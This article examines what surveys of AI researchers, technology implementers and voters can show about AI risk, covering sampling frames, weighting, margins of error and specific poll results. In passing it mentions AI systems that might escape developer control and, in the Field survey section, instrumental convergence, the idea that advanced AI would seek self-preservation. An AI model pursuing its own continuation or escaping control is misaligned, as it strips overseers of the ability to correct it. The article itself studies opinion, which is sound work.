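# Surveys of Technology Experts and Voters on AI Risk: What They Can and Cannot Establish

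## What these surveys ask, and of whom

Surveys on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) record how people expect the technology to develop, what worries them about it and what they want governments to do. Universities, polling firms, news organisations and advocacy groups run them, and campaigners, companies and legislators cite the results when they argue over regulation. Many of the best-known results come from surveys of AI researchers, who publish or work on AI methods. Survey teams usually find them through the author lists of conferences and preprints. Technology implementers, who build, buy, install or run AI systems in organisations, get less attention. They work as software engineers, IT managers or technology executives. Voters mostly have no professional link to AI, but they choose the politicians who may regulate it. Pollsters distinguish registered voters from likely voters,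 whom they expect to turn out. Many polls on AI question all adults.

"Technology expert" can mean a professor who designs training algorithms or a hospital IT manager who buys a scheduling tool, and the two know quite different things. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier survey research into studies of the general public, AI experts, and elites such as chief executives, academics and policymakers, but the IT manager does not clearly fit any of these groups.

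Surveys ask all three groups much the same kinds of questions. A forecast question asks what will happen, and events can eventually prove the answer right or wrong. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. A concern question asks how people feel, so later events cannot prove the answer wrong. In the same survey, 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. A policy question asks what someone should do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86% support for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

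Surveys have mostly asked researchers for forecasts. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such questions hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. They asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their greatest worry in their own words. Some surveys also ask researchers about policy. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about AI that might have its own experiences, found that researchers leaned against a government ban on such systems but in favour of developers adopting safeguards now.

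### Evidence about the world, about opinion and about incentives

People cite the answers to these surveys to support three different kinds of claims: how likely a harm is, what a group believes or wants, and what a politician or firm stands to gain by acting. Much of the confusion in debates over AI polling comes from treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Counting people's opinions helps measure a risk only if those people know something about it, for example because they work with the systems or have a record of accurate predictions, and Quinnipiac did not select its respondents for either. People can also be very concerned about something they think is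 improbable.

The figure is much better as evidence about opinion, provided that the sample resembles the public and people understood the question. Agreement between independent pollsters strengthens that evidence. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly. In September, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, found that 64% said the same of AI development in the United States, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The two organisations used different panels and slightly different answer options, so the match is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

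Public opinion on AI gives politicians an incentive to act only if voters care enough to reward or punish them over it, and politicians believe that they will. Labow reports that eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. A party strategist could conclude that either party could win votes on AI or that the issue does not affect how people vote, and the poll cannot establish which is right. Similarly, distrust gives companies little reason to change if it does not affect what customers do. In Pew's February survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, yet 49% used chatbots.

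A group's answers can therefore be excellent evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Voters are the best source on what voters want, but a weaker source on how likely events are. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked Americans to rate 15 global risks, each defined as an event that would do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. Taken literally, the average answers implied that about eight of the 15 would happen within ten years. That looks less implausible after the pandemic and recession of 2020, but Zhang and Dafoe suggested that respondents may have clustered around the middle option on the scale, a 40–60% chance, and they advised against reading the percentages literally. The ranking is still informative about opinion, and it put harm from AI among the less likely and less severe risks.

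### Drawing a sample

Every survey starts from a sampling frame, the list from which the pollster draws people to invite. Good lists exist for American voters. Fox News (2026) draws about 1,200 registered voters per poll at random from a national voter file. To survey adults in general, pollsters use postal addresses, and Pew estimates that the US Postal Service's file covers 90% to 98% of the population.

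Nobody keeps a list of all AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues built a list from papers in four AI-related categories of the preprint repository arXiv, which yielded 165,226 authors, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The list includes social scientists who study AI and engineers who only apply it, but omits company researchers who do not publish. Technology implementers are even harder to sample because no comparable list exists for people who install software. A general survey can identify people with related backgrounds. Of Zhang and Dafoe's 2,000 respondents, 195 had a degree in computer science or engineering and 735 had some computer science or programming experience, but neither fact shows that a person works with AI.

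Most pollsters now survey standing panels instead of recruiting new people each time, and the way they recruit a panel affects its accuracy. For a probability panel, the pollster selects households or phone numbers at random and invites the people there to join. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes contacting randomly chosen homes by letter, email, phone and interviewer visits. Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, usually for pay, after seeing an advertisement or a rewards site. Opt-in panels are cheap and fast but less accurate on average. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six samples of roughly 5,000 adults each with 28 benchmarks from government data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in panels. Much of the extra error came from people who answered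 "yes" to almost anything.

A randomly recruited panel can still differ from the population it is drawn from. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, a sign of nonresponse bias. This error arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't on the matter being studied. Pollsters try to correct imbalances by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches known features of the population. Pew weights by age, education, race, party and past vote, among other things. Weighting can only correct for what the pollster measures. If people who fear AI are more willing to answer a survey about it, matching the sample on age and education may not remove that bias.

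Claims that a sample is "representative" need checking. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers containing public surveys on AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently.

### The margin of error

Suppose a pollster could repeat a survey many times, with a fresh random sample each time. The results would scatter around the true figure for the population, and about 95% of them would fall within this distance of it:

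1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the fraction of people giving a certain answer, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much results typically vary from sample to sample. In a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The margin is largest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually quote it for p = 0.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

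The margin-of-error formula assumes that every respondent counts equally. Weighting counts some respondents more than others, which usually widens the margin. The design effect is the factor by which weighting, or another feature of the sampling, increases the variance of an estimate. Dividing the sample size, n, by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which replaces n in the formula.

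Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 registered voters whether the government should license the largest AI models. People without a university degree make up 60% of the electorate but only 300 of the respondents. The pollster therefore gives each of them a weight of 2 (60% divided by 30%) and each of the 700 graduates a weight of 0.57 (40% divided by 70%). If 70% of the non-graduates and 45% of the graduates favour licences, the raw result is 52.5% and the weighted result is 60%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 300 people now account for 60% of the total weight. Leslie Kish's common approximation for this design effect is n × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each respondent's weight. Here it is 1.43, which reduces the effective sample to about 700 and raises the margin of error from 3.0 points to 3.6.

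Published polls follow the same arithmetic. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a survey of 500 American users of large language models, reports a design effect of 1.37 and a margin of 5.1 points. The formula gives 4.4 points for 500 people and 5.1 for the effective sample of 365. When a pollster gives only the margin and sample size, a reader can calculate the design effect from them. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll had 2,140 respondents and a margin of 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 if all respondents had been weighted equally. The implied design effect is about 1.9, so the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) tells pollsters in its guidelines to discuss whether their margin is adjusted for the design effect.

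Margins of error are larger for subgroups. In AP-NORC's July 2026 poll of 1,165 adults, the margin was 3.7 points overall but 8.2 for independents, so a reported five-point shift against AI among independents could be due to chance alone.

The usual margin of error has no firm basis for opt-in samples because, as Gallup explains, nobody knows the probability that a given person would end up in the sample. AAPOR calls reporting one "misleading", in a passage that Langer (2026) quoted to AAPOR's own annual conference in *Opt-in Online Research*. Many AI polls report one anyway. Even for a probability sample, the margin covers only the chance error from random selection, not the additional error from bad wording, careless answers and nonresponse.

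### From automation polls to AI polls

Pollsters were asking Americans about machines and jobs in the 1950s. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. Regular surveys of AI researchers came later. The research group AI Impacts began its series in 2016, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers the third round.

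Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, asked the public about many of the same subjects. For their 2019 report, YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults in June 2018 and matched them down to 2,000 on gender, age, race and education, using a sampling frame built from census survey data. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, so the results depend on how well the matching and weighting worked. Developing AI was supported by 41% of respondents and opposed by 22%. Support was 58% among people with computer science or programming experience and 31% among everyone else, an early sign that people more familiar with the technology are also more enthusiastic about it. Although 82% agreed that AI or robots "require careful management", the statement is mild and mentions no trade-off, so it would be hard to reject.

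Zhang and Dafoe also asked for forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method of the 2016 researcher survey, the public forecast a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The researchers had been given a stricter definition, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained so wide a gap.

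In the public survey, 12% of people expected the long-run effect of such machines to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Researchers in 2016 gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 12% is the share of people who picked one answer from a list, while the 9% is an average of probabilities. A researcher who expects a good outcome can still contribute to that average by giving an extremely bad one some probability.

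Polling on AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By July YouGov was polling 1,001 American voters on the same wording for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of them agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The statement was written for prominent people to sign, and its drawback as a poll question is that respondents give up nothing by agreeing.

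Opinion itself changed quickly in that period. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Among adults under 30, however, it kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected local officeholders in 2022 and again in 2023, and found that support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%.

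In 2024 Pew ran a paired survey, which put similar questions to experts and the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that it included more than 5,000 members of Pew's panel and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI, all living in the United States. The expert sample included only people who had published, so an engineer who had spent years installing AI in banks but had never written a paper would not have been asked.

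## The case for asking people other than AI researchers

AI researchers know more about how the technology works than hospital managers or voters do, so surveying the other two groups needs a justification. The main one is that those groups influence what happens:

1. How much harm AI does depends on how organisations use it and on the rules they work under, as well as on what researchers invent.
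2. Technology implementers decide much about how organisations use AI.
3. Voters affect what legislators gain or lose by making rules.
4. A survey of researchers alone therefore omits people whose beliefs affect how much harm AI does.

Researchers' worries support the claim that harm depends on use. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most, nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a model leaves the laboratory. A bank decides whether trading software may act without human approval, and a hospital decides whether a doctor must confirm a model's suggested diagnosis. Surveys of published authors miss most of the people who make these choices.

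The argument applies to some harms better than others. IT managers' beliefs would hardly affect the risk that an AI system escapes its developer's control during testing, before any customer has installed it. Voters might still affect that risk, because legislators can regulate the developer. The argument also doesn't show that either group's forecasts are accurate, because people can influence an outcome without being good at forecasting it.

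Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* that governments should consider voters' views and not rely on experts alone. They reason that regulation of a powerful new technology emerges from a balance among industry, experts, governments and the voters who are also its consumers. They surveyed machine-learning researchers and American registered voters but no implementers, so their survey does not test the claim about implementers.

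Their example of a consequential split between experts and the public is nuclear power, for which they cite *Nuclear power and the public* (Ramana, 2011). In 1977, 69% of Americans told CBS News that they supported building more nuclear plants. Support fell to 46% after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and to 34% after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. By 2011 there had been almost no nuclear construction in the United States since Three Mile Island, which Ramana does not consider a coincidence. Experts were less worried. *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power* (Slovic, 1994) describes an early study in which three groups of laypeople and a small group of professional risk assessors judged the risk of death from 30 activities and technologies. Two of the lay groups rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the professionals ranked it 20th. Alvin Weinberg, a former director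 of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote in 1976 that public acceptance was "the question that we missed rather badly".

The polls do not prove that public opinion stopped reactor construction. In the mid-1970s, when most of the American public still supported building reactors, utilities were already cancelling orders as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Japan offers a more direct case. In May 2011, two months after the Fukushima disaster, Prime Minister Naoto Kan told the operator of the Hamaoka plant to shut down its reactors. According to Ramana, he did so partly because opposition was growing.

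Opponents of AI also have less to block than opponents of nuclear power. A reactor needs a site and a licence, but a company can often release software to millions of people without either. The data centres that run the software do need sites, though, and Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) lists protests against them among the signs of a widening divide over AI.

### Researchers' stakes in the answer

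AI researchers may also play down dangers they help to create, because their salaries, grants and reputations depend on the success of AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this conflict of interest as one possible reason why the researchers in their survey thought existential risks, such as human extinction, less likely than voters did. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise advise scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake.

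If researchers' stakes in AI shape their answers, those in companies should answer differently from those in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found only modest differences. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and almost none of them named environmental damage as their greatest worry. Yet they were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and lost jobs (9% against 7%), although neither worry reflects well on their employers. AI companies have a great deal of money at stake in whether they must get creators' permission to train models on their work, but 43% of researchers in industry favoured requiring it, close to the 47% in academic roles.

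This comparison could miss a bias that the whole field shares. University researchers need grants too, and some hope for jobs in industry. People who think AI is very dangerous may also avoid the field, which would make researchers less worried on average even if they all answered honestly.

Incentives can also lead people to overstate the risk. Researchers who study catastrophic risk attract funding when others take it seriously, and a company can advertise the power of its product by warning about it. Implementers have interests too, since a manager who chose a system has reason to report that it works. Conflicts of interest are therefore a good reason to survey several groups with different interests, but they do not identify an unbiased group.

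Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that their data cannot show which group is wrong, and they call the answer "indeterminate". Researchers may be complacent, or voters may be alarmed by vivid subjects such as terrorism. Both groups could also be too optimistic. Events might eventually settle the matter, but the survey covered the next decade or two, so that may take years.

Slovic's nuclear example suggests that experts and laypeople disagree partly because of what laypeople count as risk, and that neither expert complacency nor public alarm fully explains the gap. The risk assessors thought nuclear power less dangerous than laypeople did, but they thought medical X-rays more dangerous, ranking them 7th while the lay groups ranked them between 17th and 24th. A public that simply feared radiation would have feared both. Career interests do not easily explain the assessors' ranking either,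 because their profession was assessing risks, not building reactors. Laypeople described the dangers of nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic, and those of X-rays as much more benign. If people see AI as they saw nuclear power, they could be more worried than experts even if both groups expected the same number of deaths.

### The certainty trough

A theory from the sociology of technology gives a reason to doubt that implementers are better witnesses than researchers, even though they know AI systems at first hand and did not invent them. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that it is too simple to expect the people closest to a technology to be the most confident in it and those ignorant of it to be fearful.

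His best-known example is the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. People who helped produce the accuracy figures were often less sure of them than people who merely relied on them. The producers saw the assumptions and failed tests behind the figures, which users may not have seen. Supporters of rival weapons had the greatest doubts. Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964 who favoured bombers, argued publicly that the missiles were less accurate than their supporters claimed. When uncertainty is plotted against distance from the makers, the curve starts fairly high, dips for people who rely on the technology without making it (the "certainty trough"), and rises to its highest point for people alienated from it.

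If AI follows this pattern, implementers are in the trough. A manager who buys a model sees the vendor's demonstration and the test scores, but not the training runs that went wrong. She may also have staked her budget on its success. So she could be worse than a researcher at judging how often the model will fail.

The evidence that AI follows the pattern is weak. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it, citing the wide range of hopes and fears in their survey. But that range shows disagreement among thousands of people, each of whom could still be certain of their own view. The survey also had no separate group of implementers for comparison. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study, found persistent uncertainty among people who were adopting AI at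 work. One said they had found no use for AI in testing that made their work more efficient. However, some of this unease was about careers and the pace of change, and an engineer can worry about her future while trusting a tool's output too much.

MacKenzie's account also treats the makers of a technology as the best judges of its accuracy. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, found that the modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting flaws in their models. She also found it hard to separate makers from users, because people at several sites contributed to the models. Makers and users of AI are also hard to separate. One company may train a model, another may adapt it to read medical scans, and a hospital engineer may install it and see errors that never appeared in either company's tests.

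Distance from the research may not be the right measure. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post on MacKenzie's missile research, argues that people's doubts about missiles also depended on their politics, including which branch of the military they worked in and whether they were running for president. Similarly, a voter's distrust of AI can depend on whether it threatens her job as well as on how far she is from the research.

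Confidence in AI can also increase fear of it. Someone who doubts that AI will become highly capable has little reason to worry that it will overpower humanity. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable worried most about existential risk or about keeping AI aligned with human values, compared with 1% of those who did not. The survey didn't define artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. An implementer who is sure that AI works might therefore worry too little about everyday errors but a great deal about catastrophe.

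Even if implementers are poor judges of risk, they can give good evidence of how AI is used in practice. One participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* described colleagues moving up their organisation's scale of AI use, including a developer who reported writing no code for a month. Few AI researchers outside the organisation would know that. Implementers can also report which systems they have installed, what data those systems receive, who checks the output and how often it is wrong.

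### What voters know

The obvious objection to asking voters about AI's risks is that most have never built or installed an AI system. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2023 that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) quotes the remark and replies that the technology is too important to leave to technology companies. Taken literally, Schmidt's standard would also disqualify most university researchers and nearly every legislator. It is harder to dismiss the milder objection that someone whose picture of AI comes from a 2023 chatbot is poorly placed to judge the systems of 2026. Axios describes "doubters" who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots and do not use its full capabilities.

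But ignorance does not explain all public opposition. Axios also describes "resisters", who understand AI and want no part of it. In the nuclear debate, the idea that opposition comes from ignorance is called the knowledge-deficit model, and Ramana considers the evidence for it weak. One study of students in California found no significant relationship between their knowledge of nuclear power and their opinion of the nearby Diablo Canyon plant, though supporters trusted officials and industry more. Schmid (2016) similarly objects that blaming distrust on a lack of knowledge ignores decades of social science. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) argues that knowledge does not explain in any simple way why laypeople and experts differ on radiation, but that the public still needs better information.

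In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, people with computing experience were much more likely than others to support developing AI. But people who like technology are more likely to study it, so the gap does not show that knowledge of computing caused the support.

People who cannot check a technical claim themselves can reasonably judge it by how much they trust its source. On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima disaster, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assured the public that American plants could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis. Ramana reports that later checks at all 104 US reactors found that a significant number had problems that would have made some emergency equipment unusable in an accident. A voter who distrusted the Commission's assurance would have been partly right, even without knowing any physics.

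That voter would still have had no good way to estimate the probability of a meltdown, and most voters are in the same position with AI. Their answers still matter, because a mistaken fear can change the law as surely as an accurate one if enough people vote on it. People who bear a risk also have a claim to a say in whether society accepts it, even if others can calculate it better. The calculation itself may depend on values, and expertise in computer science gives nobody special authority to choose them. *Democratising Risk* argues that defining existential risk as a loss of value ties the study of it to one group's ideas of what is valuable.

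### Whether policy should follow public opinion

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), argues that the public should help decide what AI is for. She criticises a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI. She observes that the statement mentions society only as a beneficiary.

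Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, followed by live online discussions and then citizens' assemblies, rather than having governments simply follow polls. In these assemblies, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, study and debate an issue before making recommendations. She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that AI models can narrow the range of moral views. To show that public input can improve AI, she cites a 2023 project in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans. A model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own. That result is encouraging, but reducing bias in a chatbot is much easier than regulating catastrophic risk.

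A poll is a weaker form of participation than an assembly. Tahaei and colleagues place surveys on the fourth of eight rungs in Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. At this level, "consultation", officials ask for opinions but keep the decision. Tahaei and colleagues consider consultation a legitimate step but not enough alone, and they warn of "participation washing", in which it only appears to give the public influence. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, supporters of randomly chosen assemblies believe that such groups can pool diverse knowledge while avoiding the polarisation of ordinary politics.

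The case for giving experts more weight is that mistakes about risk can do harm. If regulators had followed the lay rankings in Slovic's example, they would have concentrated on reactors and paid little attention to medical X-rays, which the professionals considered a greater risk. Public opinion can also change faster than good policy. CBS News found that American approval of new reactors fell from 57% in 2008 to 43% shortly after Fukushima, although the accident had not altered any American reactor. Defenders of the public could reply that the accident was new evidence about what can go wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, despite their interest in voters, worry that democracies are "subject to the whims of voters" and may struggle to respond to rapid technological change.

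One compromise is to give citizens and experts different tasks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, but can help set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Officials could then act quickly within those limits.

A legislator could read polls in the same way. Majority support for slowing AI development may show that voters would give up some speed for safety, and experts have no better claim than anyone else to decide that trade-off. But voters may also be assuming that a slowdown would make AI safer, which could be false if less careful developers in other countries caught up. The legislator can accept the voters' priority and still ask experts whether a slowdown would improve safety.

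## What surveys of technology implementers have found

Few surveys have asked technology implementers about AI risk, and survey teams have often combined implementers' answers with those of academics. The teams also disagree about who counts as an implementer, so their results depend heavily on whom they looked for and whom they recruited.

### Finding people who build and install AI

Nobody keeps a list of implementers, so survey teams mostly question whomever they can reach. Academics who study software engineering have long had the same trouble finding programmers. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, reviewed recent studies in the field and found that few used random sampling, which they attribute mainly to the lack of complete lists. Official statistics do not fill the gap because, according to *Challenges in Survey Research* (2019), they split software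 engineering across several categories, and many companies outside the software industry also write software.

In *Worse Than Spam*, Baltes and Diehl (2017) describe recruiting 394 people without a list for a 2013 survey on how developers use sketches and diagrams. Their own contacts supplied 46. Posts in online communities and requests to German software companies produced about 66 more, although most of the companies never replied. A single article on a German news site for developers brought in about 43% of all responses. The respondents were older and more experienced than those in that year's much larger survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Survey teams can check age and experience against such a benchmark, but they have none for how much implementers worry about AI.

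Paid research platforms are quicker but rely on people describing themselves honestly. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) recruited partly through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers selected people with related skills, such as coding, and then screened them with questions about their AI experience. The survey's description said that participants had to be AI practitioners, so people who wanted the payment could tell that they needed to claim AI experience.

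### Who counts as an implementer

Survey teams have used several labels for groups that include implementers. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin) surveyed "practitioners", and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed "AI experts". METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed "technical workers" in 2026. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) draws on focus groups of "tech workers", and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used the same term for some of the voters in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Nextgov's *49% of Tech Pros Believe AI Poses ‘Existential Threat’ to Humanity* covers an older survey of "IT professionals" by Spiceworks, which runs an online community for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of "experts" on AI risk.

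| Study | Who qualified | Respondents | Of whom in industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loakman and Lin | People who said they worked on AI in academia or industry and rated their own knowledge of it at least 3 out of 5 | 76 | 7 to 33 |
| Field | People with graduate coursework or a year's professional experience in machine learning | 111 | About 14 |
| METR | Software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students, founders and managers | 349 | Up to 220 |
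| *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* | American workers in six job functions, from engineering to public relations | 30 | Not stated, but only 4 worked on training models |
| AIPI | Californians who said they worked in tech | Not published | Not published |
| Spiceworks, as reported by Nextgov | IT professionals in North America, Europe, Asia and Latin America | 1,400 | Not stated |
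| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | People with at least two years' work or three substantial publications on AI risk | 272 | 39, including 9 at leading AI companies |

Some of the counts of industry respondents are estimates. Loakman and Lin received responses from 69 academics and 33 people in industry, then excluded 26 of these 102 because their self-rated knowledge was too low. If all 26 worked in industry, only 7 industry respondents remained. Field gives the percentage of respondents in each type of job, and these percentages are consistent with a total of 86 respondents, 14 of them in industry.

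The definitions also classify similar people differently. A hospital IT manager who buys a scheduling tool would fit Spiceworks' definition but would probably have counted as the public for Loakman and Lin. About 30% of their public respondents, or some 64 people, worked in technology outside AI, so the comparison between practitioners and the public is partly a comparison between two kinds of technology worker. Loakman and Lin found no statistically significant difference between these 64 or so people and the rest of the public, but with so few people they could have detected only a large one.

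### Views of AI's dangers

Spiceworks' survey has by far the largest sample of implementers, but it dates from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 1,400 IT professionals surveyed, 49% said that innovations in AI could lead to human extinction. The word "could" makes this a weak statement, since someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand can agree with it. Slightly more respondents expected major data privacy problems (55%) or thought AI put IT jobs at risk (51%). Many respondents planned to use AI anyway, and 67% said it would be critical to future business strategies.

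According to Nextgov, Spiceworks played down the extinction result in its survey report by joking that IT professionals like films about misbehaving AI. Spiceworks makes money by helping technology companies reach IT buyers, so it had some reason to present those buyers as ready for AI. A security company that surveys security officers has the opposite incentive, because worried officers buy more protection. Readers should check who paid for such surveys before comparing the results.

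Field wanted to know why experts disagree about catastrophe, and whether they had encountered the arguments for worrying about it. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. He asked how well they knew various technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The paper's summary states that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values, or had heard only the name.

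These figures show a gap in knowledge, but part of it may be unfamiliarity with specialist vocabulary in general. For example, 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool of machine learning. People can also hold a view without knowing its name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

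Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worry could also lead people to read about safety, and he recruited most of his safety researchers through a safety fellowship.

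He also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants' opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings might have had more effect. But a short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

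Field's results for industry are too imprecise to show whether engineers worry less than academics. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in industry gave an average of 3.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics. With 14 people in one group and 57 in the other, the standard error of that difference is about 0.36, larger than the difference itself. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, too far below the other groups to dismiss as chance even in such a small sample. However, people in industry disagreed more strongly than either of the other groups that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

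Loakman and Lin asked about AI's effect on society rather than about catastrophe. They collected responses in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and encouraged participants to share the survey. Among practitioners, 46% thought AI was currently having a negative effect and 51% expected a negative effect over the longer term. Among the public, the figures were 83% and 77%. Practitioners were also more willing to let companies train models on publicly available data without explicit consent (31% against 4%). Loakman and Lin note a possible conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help practitioners' careers.

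Of Loakman and Lin's practitioners, 33% expected AI to have a good long-term effect, compared with 56% of the experts in Pew's 2024 survey. Pew surveyed American authors, while most of Loakman and Lin's respondents were European, and the two teams recruited differently. Either difference could explain the gap. Loakman and Lin also combined industry and academic respondents in their results, and at least 43 of their 76 practitioners were academics, so these figures don't show what implementers thought.

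### A subgroup of unknown size

A cheaper way to survey technology workers is to ask everyone in a general poll whether they work in tech, then report the tech workers' answers separately. AIPI did this in its July 2024 poll on Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for advanced AI. It found that 64% of tech workers supported the bill and 17% opposed it, compared with 58% and 20% of other respondents. AIPI put the result in the headline of its press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*.

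AIPI did not publish the number of tech workers or a margin of error for them. A reader can estimate the number, however, because the overall result is an average of the results for tech workers and everyone else, weighted by the size of each group. If w is the share of tech workers in the weighted sample, then:

overall result = w × (tech workers' result) + (1 − w) × (everyone else's result)

Rearranging gives:

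w = (overall − everyone else) / (tech workers − everyone else)

One question in the AIPI poll asked about creating a new state body to oversee AI developers. Support was 53% overall, 71% among tech workers and 51% among everyone else, which implies that tech workers made up (53 − 51)/(71 − 51), or 10%, of the weighted sample. AIPI rounded its percentages, so any single estimate is rough, but only a share between about 8% and 14% fits every question in the poll. That is roughly 80 to 140 of the 1,000 respondents, if the weighting did not greatly change the tech workers' share.

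For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 64% would be between 8 and 11 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because AIPI's overall margin of 5.2 points implies an unusually high design effect of about 2.8. By comparison, the spread of weights YouGov published for Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) implies a design effect of only about 1.1. If AIPI's design effect also applies to its tech workers, their margin is between 13 and 18 points.

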